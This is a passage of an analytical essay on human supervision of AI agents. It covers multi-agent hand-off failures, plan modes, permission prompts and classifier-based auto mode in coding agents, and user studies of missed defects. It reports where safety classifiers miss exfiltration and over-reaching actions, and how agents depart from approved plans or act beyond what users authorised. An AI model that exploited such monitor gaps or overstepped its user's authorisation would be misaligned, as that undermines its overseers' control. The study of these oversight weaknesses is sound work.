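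Cemri and colleagues compared prompt changes with workflow changes on ChatDev, using 32 small programming jobs. The original system succeeded on 25 per cent of them. Rewriting the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation raised this to 34.4 per cent. The workflow change kept the team working until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, or until the run reached a limit. With this change, the system succeeded on 40.6 per cent of the jobs. The two changes differed by only two jobs, and in a mathematics test with another system the prompt change helped at least as much. The experiment did not measure whether the agents kept to their roles.

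### How often teams fail at a hand-off

For their larger study, Cemri and colleagues collected logs from seven systems, including ChatDev, the AppWorld team and HyperAgent, a coding system with agents called Planner, Navigator, Editor and Executor. They identified 14 types of failure in 150 logs and refined the definitions with expert annotators. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a check, a language model agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77, and it then labelled 1,642 logs.

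The obvious violations were rare. Disobeying a role made up about 1.5 per cent of the labelled failures, ignoring another agent's input about 2 per cent, and withholding information less than 1 per cent. Failing to ask for clarification made up about 7 per cent. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen without a hand-off, were more common, at about 13 per cent.

These are shares of failures rather than rates per message, so they don't measure how often a hand-off goes wrong. They may also undercount withheld information, because a judge can apply that label only if the log shows that one agent had the information and another needed it. A low rate of role violations doesn't mean that the stages are separate, because an agent can keep to its role while working across several stages, as Anthropic's subagents do.

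Which types of failure apply may also depend on how much the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, and argues that some of the 14 types, such as repeating steps, only make sense if the agents share a process. Its own list of failures includes distorting the scope of a delegated task and delegating a task without integrating the result. Anthropic had a similar problem when its lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

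### What an analyst loses with a summary

If an analyst receives only the researcher's summary, it can't learn more about the question than the original evidence contained, and it will usually learn less. Let Q be the true answer, E the evidence and S a summary written from E alone. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information, I, and the data processing inequality states that

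I(Q; S) ≤ I(Q; E)

The two sides are equal only if the summary keeps everything in the evidence that is relevant to the question. A researcher who doesn't know what the analyst will ask next can't easily judge what to keep.

A summary can omit where a claim came from. Suppose two subagents each report that a company is about to close a factory. The analyst starts at even odds and knows that sources like theirs are right 80 per cent of the time. If the two sources are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If both subagents read the same press release, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the summaries don't name their sources, the analyst can't tell from them which case applies.

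A summary can also hide how little evidence there was. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found anything substantial.

Anthropic's remedy is to have subagents save their full output in files and send the lead agent a short reference. The lead agent can then open the file, but it has to notice when the reference isn't enough, and the file contains only what the subagent chose to save.

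The inequality describes an ideal reader, which a language model isn't. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, argues that models make worse decisions as their context grows, so a short, accurate summary may serve an analyst better than 200 pages of evidence. His example is Cognition's review agent, which works best when it doesn't share the coding agent's context. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58 per cent of them severe. But the reviewer reads the changed code itself rather than a summary. It doesn't see the coding agent's history or explanations, and it can look up anything else it needs, so the example supports independent checking more than it supports summaries.

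### The case for a single agent

Yan argued in 2025 that developers should normally use one agent with one continuous context. Suppose a developer instead asks a team of agents to copy Flappy Bird, a simple mobile game. One subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario, and another builds a bird that doesn't look or move like the original. Giving both subagents the full request would help prevent these misunderstandings, but they could still choose clashing visual styles because neither can see the other's work. As Yan puts it, "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that writes code makes many decisions that it never reports, so an orchestrator can't pass them on.

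This is a good argument against dividing decision selection from implementation, since it implies that whoever carries out a plan also fills in its details. It is a weaker argument against dividing up searches, because two subagents that look up different companies' directors rarely need to agree on anything. Even a single agent may need summaries. For very long tasks, Yan suggests having another model compress the agent's history, which he says is hard to get right.

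By April 2026, Yan had found some teams that worked. In these, several agents contribute searches, reviews or advice, but only one makes changes. Cognition had also begun to let a managing Devin split large jobs among other Devins, though the managers tended to treat the others as if they had the same context. Yan's evidence comes from products his company sells, and he gives no controlled comparison. Still, a harness can use permissions to enforce the division between agents that only read and the one that writes.

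### Boundaries that a supervisor can use

A team does no better than its individual agents on the assignment test, since an agent given the role of "researcher" also analyses information and makes decisions. The messages between agents are easier to label than the steps inside each agent, particularly if the developer restricts the messages' format.

Separate agents help more with the setting test if they have separate permissions. Like CaMeL, a team can stop the agent that reads web pages from using the ordering tool, although an injected instruction could still pass between agents in a message. Analysis is still as hard to set as in ReAct, because a person who replaces the analyst receives material that the researcher agents have already interpreted.

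Teams do best on the inspection test. Anthropic's lead agent already waits for each group of subagents to finish, so the harness could show their findings to a supervisor before the lead agent combines them. A developer could also make a single agent stop and list its findings, which would keep the shared context that Yan recommends. But in a team, the lead agent receives only the subagents' messages unless it opens the saved files, so the supervisor can see the same material that the conclusion will rest on.

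*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, proposes checks on the instructions each agent receives, on hand-offs and on the final result. It warns that checking each component can't replace checking the whole, because components that each work as designed can still cause a failure together. In Yan's game, a supervisor could reasonably approve the bird and the background one at a time and only discover that they don't match when both are on the screen.

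## Plan modes and permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent reads and changes a software project and runs commands on the developer's computer. Its supervisor, usually the developer, can check its work at two points. In a plan review, the supervisor inspects the agent's proposed plan before the agent may carry it out, so the review is a checkpoint on decision selection. At a permission prompt, the supervisor decides whether to approve one tool call before it runs, so the prompt is a checkpoint just before action implementation. CaMeL also finishes its plan before acting, but its interpreter follows the plan exactly, whereas a coding agent can depart from a plan its supervisor has approved.

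### What an agent may do while planning

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user switches to plan mode with a keyboard shortcut or a typed command. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the agent then reads files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to explore the project, and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the source code. The harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, the harness doesn't block edits, and only the agent's instructions keep it from making them.

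Shell commands need separate treatment because a command can read a file or delete it. By default, a second model called the classifier reviews these commands during planning. If the classifier is unavailable or the user has turned this review off, the harness runs any command on its built-in list of read-only commands and asks the user about the rest.

When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and continue in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. The user can also approve it and check each edit by hand, keep planning and tell the agent what to change, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Once the user approves the plan, the agent leaves plan mode and starts editing under the chosen kind of supervision.

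A rival agent from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, follows the same pattern. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan, which the user previews and approves before any editing starts. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements and major restructuring, but not for obvious bug fixes. The agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, so the model sometimes determines whether the user gets a plan to review.

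### A double charge, from plan to prompt

Suppose the online shop charges some customers twice, and a developer asks Claude Code, in plan mode, to find and fix the fault. The agent reads the checkout code, runs the existing tests and finds that a double click on "Pay" sends two payment requests. Its plan explains this and proposes to disable the button after the first click. The developer knows that customers with slow connections also reload the page, which would still send a second request. So the developer chooses to keep planning and asks for a fix on the server. In the revised plan, the server gives each checkout a number, stores it in a new database column and refuses a second payment with the same number.

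At this point the developer is reviewing a decision. The agent hasn't changed any code, the other options are still open, and the diagnosis appears next to the proposal.

The developer approves the revised plan and chooses to check edits by hand. The harness shows each proposed edit and waits for approval. Later it shows a command that runs the tests, and then one that adds the column to a database. The developer might notice that the second command names the live database instead of the test copy, a mistake that the plan could not have revealed. But at none of these prompts is the developer asked whether the fix belongs in the browser or on the server. Without a plan review, the agent would have made that choice before proposing the first edit.

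Plan modes and permission prompts are both at step 5 of the ten-point scale (action after approval), although the person approves a whole approach in plan mode and a single call at a permission prompt.

### Choices that the plan leaves open

Planning can have side effects. The agent ran the shop's tests to find the cause of the double charge, and a test can write to a database or contact another company's server. Blocking edits to the source code doesn't prevent this, so the supervisor still depends on the classifier or on permission prompts while the agent plans.

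The plan also leaves many decisions to the agent. In the example, it doesn't specify how long the shop should keep the checkout numbers or what a customer should see after a refused second payment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how users and the agent divide such decisions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

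These figures cover interactive sessions in general, with or without plan mode, and depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. But they show why approving a plan gives people less control than it seems to. Anthropic calls choosing what code to write execution, but in the four-stage model it is still decision selection. A plan review covers the part of that stage that people already tend to control and leaves most of the rest to the agent.

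### Which limits the harness enforces

Some restrictions on Claude Code are in the harness's code, while others depend on how a model interprets text:

| Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| No edits to source code before approval | The harness, unless the user has made bypassing permissions possible in a terminal session |
| Only safe shell commands while planning | Usually the classifier, otherwise a read-only list and the user |
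| A rule that forbids a particular command | The harness, in every mode |
| "Don't push until I've reviewed it", typed in the conversation | In auto mode, the classifier, as long as the message is still in the context |
| The steps of the approved plan | The agent's own model |

The fourth limit, a restriction stated in a message, can disappear without the user noticing, because the harness shortens long conversations to make room and may remove that message. Anthropic therefore recommends a formal rule for anything that needs a guarantee. But the rule matches a command as written, so it may miss a different command with the same effect.

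The last limit is the weakest, because the harness does not check actions against the approved plan. In auto mode, the classifier is supposed to block actions that go beyond the user's request, but it does not review every action. If the agent returned to its first idea and disabled the button instead of changing the server, it would need only an ordinary edit to a project file, and auto mode allows most such edits without consulting the classifier.

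### How closely agents keep to a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured departures from a plan in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research system for repairing software. The standard instructions told it to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and then validate the change with tests. The researchers scored each run by

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

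Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run, and order is the share that first appear in the planned sequence. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests has a compliance of 0.93, although many developers would welcome the extra check.

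Compliance varied with the model. With Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, the agent nearly always went through the planned phases in order but added others. With GPT-5 mini, it often skipped the test that reproduces the bug when the bug was easier. When the researchers changed the plan to put this test after the code change, the agent with Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate for all four models but clearly improved compliance for only one.

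An agent can score high without following instructions. Devstral-small went through much the same phases without any plan, which suggests that it had learned them in training. Departing from the plan can also be useful. In some runs with the standard plan, the agent wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped that test and fixed the bug.

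*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote their own plans. A ReAct loop then received each plan as text, but nothing enforced it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, only 12 to 25 per cent of runs completed every checkable step in the declared order, depending on the model. This is a strict standard, since an agent with an independent 76 per cent chance of following each of five steps would meet it only about a quarter of the time.

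It may also be hard to tell whether an agent has followed its plan. The researchers judged this with a rule-based program, which they checked against two people's judgments of 100 runs from a simulated household. The program agreed only weakly with each person (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), but the two people agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, and a supervisor who compares a finished run with its plan may face the same difficulty.

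Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce a plan's structure. With one model, DeepSeek-V4, the agent fixed 38.4 per cent of the bugs without a plan, 36.0 per cent with a plan as text and 44.2 per cent with the most successful of four enforced structures. The last figure overstates the benefit because the researchers could identify the best structure only after trying all four. When the model chose a structure for each task, the agent fixed 41.5 per cent.

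The same study also found that a plan can read well and still fail, which matters to anyone who reviews plans. In the household tasks, a language model rated the quality of each plan, and its ratings had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded (correlations of at most 0.18 in absolute value). Most plans received high ratings, which makes a strong correlation less likely, and a developer who knows the project might judge plans better.

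The two studies show that agents often depart from a plan given to them only as text. Neither study tested plans that a user had read and approved, or the latest commercial agents, so they don't show how often Claude Code departs from a plan after the user has reviewed it.

### A classifier in place of the prompt

Until August 2026, a new Claude Code session normally asked for permission before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users switched the prompts off, and auto mode was meant particularly for them.

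For each action in auto mode, the harness first applies the user's rules, then allows most file reads and edits inside the project. Most other actions go to the classifier. In the original design, a fast yes-or-no filter errs towards blocking, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

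The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or most tool results. A malicious web page therefore can't influence it directly, and the agent can't persuade it with a plausible excuse. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Similarly, in the UK institute's test of Astra, a checking model missed more violations when it also read the agent's reasoning.

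The drawback is that the classifier checks a decision without most of the evidence behind it. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier has no way to distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up.

Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's words as authorising more than they did. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed set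 of changes, and hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history.

Cursor, another coding tool, also has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions and sends feedback to the agent when it blocks one. The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats in this mode. The ten-point scale has no step for a computer that needs another computer's approval, but for the user, most calls have moved from step 5, where the user approves an action in advance, to about step 7, where the agent acts and the user finds out afterwards.

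### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts by August, when Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most of its individual and team subscriptions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex but think about plans.

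The approval rate alone can't show whether users review prompts carefully. If one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent of them and a completely careless one 100 per cent. So attentive users might also approve 97 per cent of prompts if their agent rarely proposes anything harmful. Rejected plans are ambiguous too, since a developer may reject a plan simply because another approach seems better. That reason rarely applies to a request for permission to run a test.

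An experiment gives more direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

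Combining the testers' decisions with the classifier's would have helped very little. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. But the testers weren't risking their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would. Clearly dangerous commands may also be easier for a classifier to judge than the ambiguous actions in Anthropic's set of 52. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve harmful commands without noticing, but weaker evidence of how often developers do so at work.

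Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and published them to justify changing the default. Anthropic concedes, though, that someone who carefully checks every action would arguably lose protection by switching to auto mode, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

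### From approving to interrupting

Users may also approve more because they have found another way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code when its default settings still required manual approval. About 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval among users with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750.

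More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic infers that experienced users let the agent work but watch it and step in when needed. On this reading, a high approval rate reflects well-founded trust, and users now supervise by interrupting the agent rather than by responding to permission prompts.

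This is plausible, but a turn is an awkward unit to measure it by. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, an expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. That study defined expertise as command of the task rather than number of sessions. But if turns also grow from five actions to 12 as users gain experience, the interruption rate falls from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. Experienced users could then be interrupting more turns while checking the agent's actions less closely.

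Users' reasons for interrupting are also mixed. A model that classified 500,000 interruptions attributed 32 per cent to missing technical context or corrections and 17 per cent to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, users already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who persist for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

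An interruption also differs from a permission prompt because it can come after the action. If the agent starts rewriting the wrong file, the developer can stop it and restore the old version. If it deletes the live payment records, stopping it a minute later may not bring them back. Watching the agent therefore works best for reversible actions, while approval in advance is more useful when an action can't be undone.

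### Where the boundaries hold

Coding agents do unexpectedly well on the assignment test if the categories are phases of a bug fix. Liu and colleagues had two people sort 320 actions into finding, reproducing, changing and validating, and their labels matched the automatic method's almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.99). But these phases are not the four stages of automation. A new test counts as reproduction before the first code change and as validation afterwards, although in both cases the agent creates a file to learn something. The approved plan is easier to assign to the stages, because it records an analysis and a decision before the agent changes the source code.

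Plan mode and the permission settings let a developer easily change how much of the work they control. For example, they can keep the same plan and either check every edit or let the agent edit alone. But the settings are not fully independent. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so a developer who switches to it to avoid approving commands may also hand over decisions about what the software should do. One of the options at the end of a plan review both approves the plan and switches on auto mode.

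On the inspection test, plan review provides a real pause between decision and action. One optional setting separates the two further by clearing the planning context when the developer approves the plan. The agent then continues without the files and results it read while planning, so it has to rely more on the text the developer reviewed. However, details the plan omits may be lost, as they may be when one agent passes another a summary.

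Permission prompts also pass the inspection test in principle, but the experiment with paid testers suggests that many people don't use the opportunity to inspect. For edits to project files, developers can instead inspect the complete change before merging it into the shared version. Auto mode normally blocks the agent from merging a change that no person has approved. In the double-charge example, the developer could use this review to check the finished code against the approved plan and see whether the fix is on the server. The review wouldn't help with a command that had already altered the live database, so that command still needs a check before it runs.

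## Experiments on people who supervise agents

In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers who supervised Claude Code approved a clearly dangerous command. They all worked with the same kind of prompt, so the experiment can't show whether people get worse at catching an agent's errors as they hand over more of the work. A few other experiments have varied the amount of automation, as the studies in cockpits and control rooms did.

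He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) came closest to the older method in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They varied the user's involvement in planning and in execution separately.

### Four ways to share six everyday tasks

The agent ran on GPT-3.5. It wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. The actions were simulated, so nobody's money was at risk. The 248 participants came from an online recruitment platform and earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

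Each participant worked in one of four conditions. In two, the participant could not change the agent's plan, and in the other two the participant could edit, add, delete or split its steps. The agent either executed the plan automatically or let the participant approve each action, send feedback or replace the action with another. Planning here is mostly decision selection and execution is mostly action implementation, although the agent still made some choices during execution.

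The table shows the percentage of correct results. "User plans" and "user executes" mean that the participant could intervene at that point.

| Task | What was wrong | All automatic | User executes | User plans | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan put both in one step | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | The plan omitted a search for the full card number | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
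| Television repair | The plan had a superfluous last step | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Weekday alarms | Nothing | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Return flight | Nothing | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | The agent often picked the wrong itinerary | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The averages do not differ significantly, but taking part helped with some of the agent's mistakes and spoiled some of its good work.

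### Two transactions in one step

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan listed both transactions under a single main step. Since the agent turned each main step into one action, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

Approving each action did not help, because participants could not add a step once execution had begun. Those who could edit the plan were able to split the step in two, but only 10 to 13 per cent of them got a correct result.

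Most participants had seen nothing wrong with the plan. When they could not edit it, 80 to 89 per cent said they trusted it. He et al. attribute this to plans that look plausible even when they are wrong, and one participant saw no room for improvement. But the plan did cover both transactions, so anyone who judged it only by its content was right to approve it. The decision was sound, but half of it was lost in implementation because of the program's rule for translating plans into actions, which participants had met only in a tutorial.

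More people noticed the problem afterwards. In the fully automatic condition, 11 per cent distrusted the plan, while 48 per cent distrusted the result, which they saw after the agent had bought the euros. A missing transaction is probably easier to spot in a list of two completed actions than in a plan with a dozen lines.

The repair task had a similar fault. The plan's last step was to notify the user, but the agent had no action for that, so it requested the repair a second time. At least 90 per cent of the participants who couldn't edit this plan trusted it.

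### Good plans made worse

The agent's plan for the alarms was perfect, and participants who could edit it often made it worse. Its average rating fell from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 in one condition and 4.8 in the other, and fewer alarms were set correctly. Plans for the flight and the trip also got worse. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so most were willing to intervene but often couldn't tell which plans needed changing.

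Taking part in execution did less harm. In the task of the trip to Japan, the plan was good but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Taking part in execution raised the success rate there from 6 to 23 per cent. More than three quarters of these participants still got a wrong result, even though they could have rejected the agent's choice. Participants who took part in planning or execution reported a heavier workload on several measures and less confidence in the stage they had worked on.

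Full automation did better than full involvement on the two tasks with no fault (95 and 98 per cent, against 82 and 90) and worse on the currency and travel tasks (0 and 6, against 13 and 22). This pattern only resembles the lumberjack effect, which concerns what automation does to the person. Participants in the fully automatic condition had no way to intervene, so the scores in that condition are the agent's.

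Whether participants noticed a wrong result is a better measure of that. On the currency task, 48 per cent distrusted the wrong result after fully automatic execution and 44 per cent after approving each action themselves, so people who had handed over more were no worse at noticing the failure. With about 63 people in each condition, however, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to 20 percentage points. Participants also reported only whether they trusted the outcome, and someone can distrust an outcome without knowing what is wrong with it.

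### Planning with the agent

Designers of co-planning systems, in which a person and an agent write the plan together, expect more from the person. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that shows its plan in an editor before it starts. The paper hypothesises that working on the plan early will save the user work later and make success more likely, because the user may know things about the task that the agent doesn't, or may plan better.

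Participants in the study by He and colleagues had little such knowledge to contribute, because the bank account, the broken television and the holiday were all invented. Someone planning their own holiday would be more likely to notice an itinerary that skipped the place they most wanted to see, so the experiment may understate what users can add to plans for their own work.

It also prevented them from going back. One participant suggested a cycle of planning, testing, observing and planning again. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for scientific researchers that allows this. The researcher and the agent work in a shared document, where they can divide the work between them and alternate between planning steps and carrying them out. In the currency task, a user of such a system could have added the missing sale after seeing that the agent had only bought euros.

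*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports how 12 employees of a large technology company checked Magentic-UI's work on three tasks that sometimes caused errors. All 12 used the same system, so the study is more useful for learning how people check an agent's work than for comparing amounts of automation.

### A copilot and an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two amounts of automation. Twenty students worked on programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, and with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on problems of the same type.

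The students used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. Even so, their solutions were correct about 35 per cent more often with the agent and took about half as much of their time. They also reported less mental effort, but some had trouble understanding what the agent had done.

This is the routine benefit that the older experiments would predict. Chen and colleagues did not measure the corresponding cost, because they combined cases where the agent was right with cases where it was wrong. They chose problems that existing agents did not solve alone, so the students must sometimes have had to correct the agent, but the overall score doesn't show how well the students did this.

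Workload seems to depend on what the person still has to do. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the load on people trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the size of the code. The proposed reason is that they had to read the code and also compare the assistant's explanation with their own. An agent that writes the code, rather than explaining it, can still save a programmer effort.

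All the participants in these experiments were real people. Other researchers have tested interactive agents with simulated users, which are language models playing the person's part. Chen and colleagues point out that it is difficult to simulate the nuances of real users. Simulated users are particularly unsuitable for studying the lumberjack effect, which depends on human attention and on what people remember of work they didn't do.

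### Defects that passed the checks

The most informative study of error detection is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

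Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not simply skipped the checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks, such as rereading the task or trying the code on an example. Most of the failures came later:

| Progress towards fixing the defect | Cases |
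|---|---|
| Silent defects | 71 |
| Participant made some additional check | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. One task shows why an additional check often achieved nothing. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

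These steps resemble situation awareness, although the researchers did not measure it under that name. In five cases, the evidence of the defect was on the screen, but the participant did not understand what it meant. A session log would record that the participant had run a relevant test, so it would mislead a manager who used it to judge how well the person supervised.

Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 per cent in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first solutions had actually performed. One participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. This feedback apparently helped, though practice may have helped too. At work, people may not find out about a silent defect for months, so they may not get such feedback.

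An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent, so another set of tasks would have given a different overall rate.

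More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the pattern is what one would expect if supervising an agent draws on the same knowledge as doing the task.

### Coding help and later understanding

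If supervision depends on skill, it matters whether people still acquire that skill when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

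The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was substantial (0.74 standard deviations, p = .01) and was largest on debugging questions, the part of the quiz most relevant to finding an agent's mistakes. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

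Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people who had AI help by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
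| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |

People who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI. But participants chose how they worked, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the library to begin with, so we can't conclude from the table that asking for explanations would have helped the others. Each row includes only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little.

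This experiment tested how people learn a skill, not how they take over from an agent. The assistant did not fail, and nobody had to finish work it had begun. InfoQ (2026) reports Tom Smykowski's objection that the experiment measures learning a new library, not programming ability in general. That is a fair limit on the result, but supervisors of coding agents often face unfamiliar libraries because the agent can choose one they have never used. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, since the user doesn't have to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

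### What a test of the lumberjack effect needs

An experiment on the lumberjack effect has to compare at least two degrees of automation and measure routine and failure performance on the same task. Otherwise, different tasks could explain any difference between the two kinds of performance. The agent itself also has to fail, which the automation in the disputed nuclear experiment did not do.

| Study | Two or more degrees | Routine and failure performance on the same task | Failure of the agent itself |
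|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | No, the faults were in different tasks from the faultless runs | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No, one combined score | Probably, but not measured separately |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No | Partly, the same tasks appeared with and without defects | Yes |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | No | No | Sometimes |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes, with and without AI | No, a quiz afterwards | No |

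None of these studies meets all three conditions. Together they show that people often miss an agent's errors and can be confident even when they miss them. They don't show that having the agent do more causes people to miss more errors, since programmers also overlook defects when they write code by hand, and Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that wrote code by hand.

### One agent in three versions

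A suitable experiment could use the online shop's late orders. Participants with experience in customer service would each handle about 40 orders with one of three versions of the same agent:

- The evidence version retrieves the order and tracking records and states what they indicate, such as "the parcel is probably lost".
- The recommendation version also proposes a remedy, such as a replacement.
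- The execution version also carries out the remedy and reports it, and the participant can cancel it before the parcel leaves the warehouse.

All three would show the same records. Otherwise, automating the decision could also hide the analysis, as the command display did in the icing experiment.

The planted error would also have to be the same in each version. An agent that only gathers evidence can't send a parcel to the wrong address, so that error couldn't be used to compare the versions. A wrong analysis can occur in all of them, such as reporting a parcel as lost when customs is holding it. Each order would have a correct and an incorrect analysis, and participants would see one of the two at random, so routine and failure performance would be measured on the same orders.

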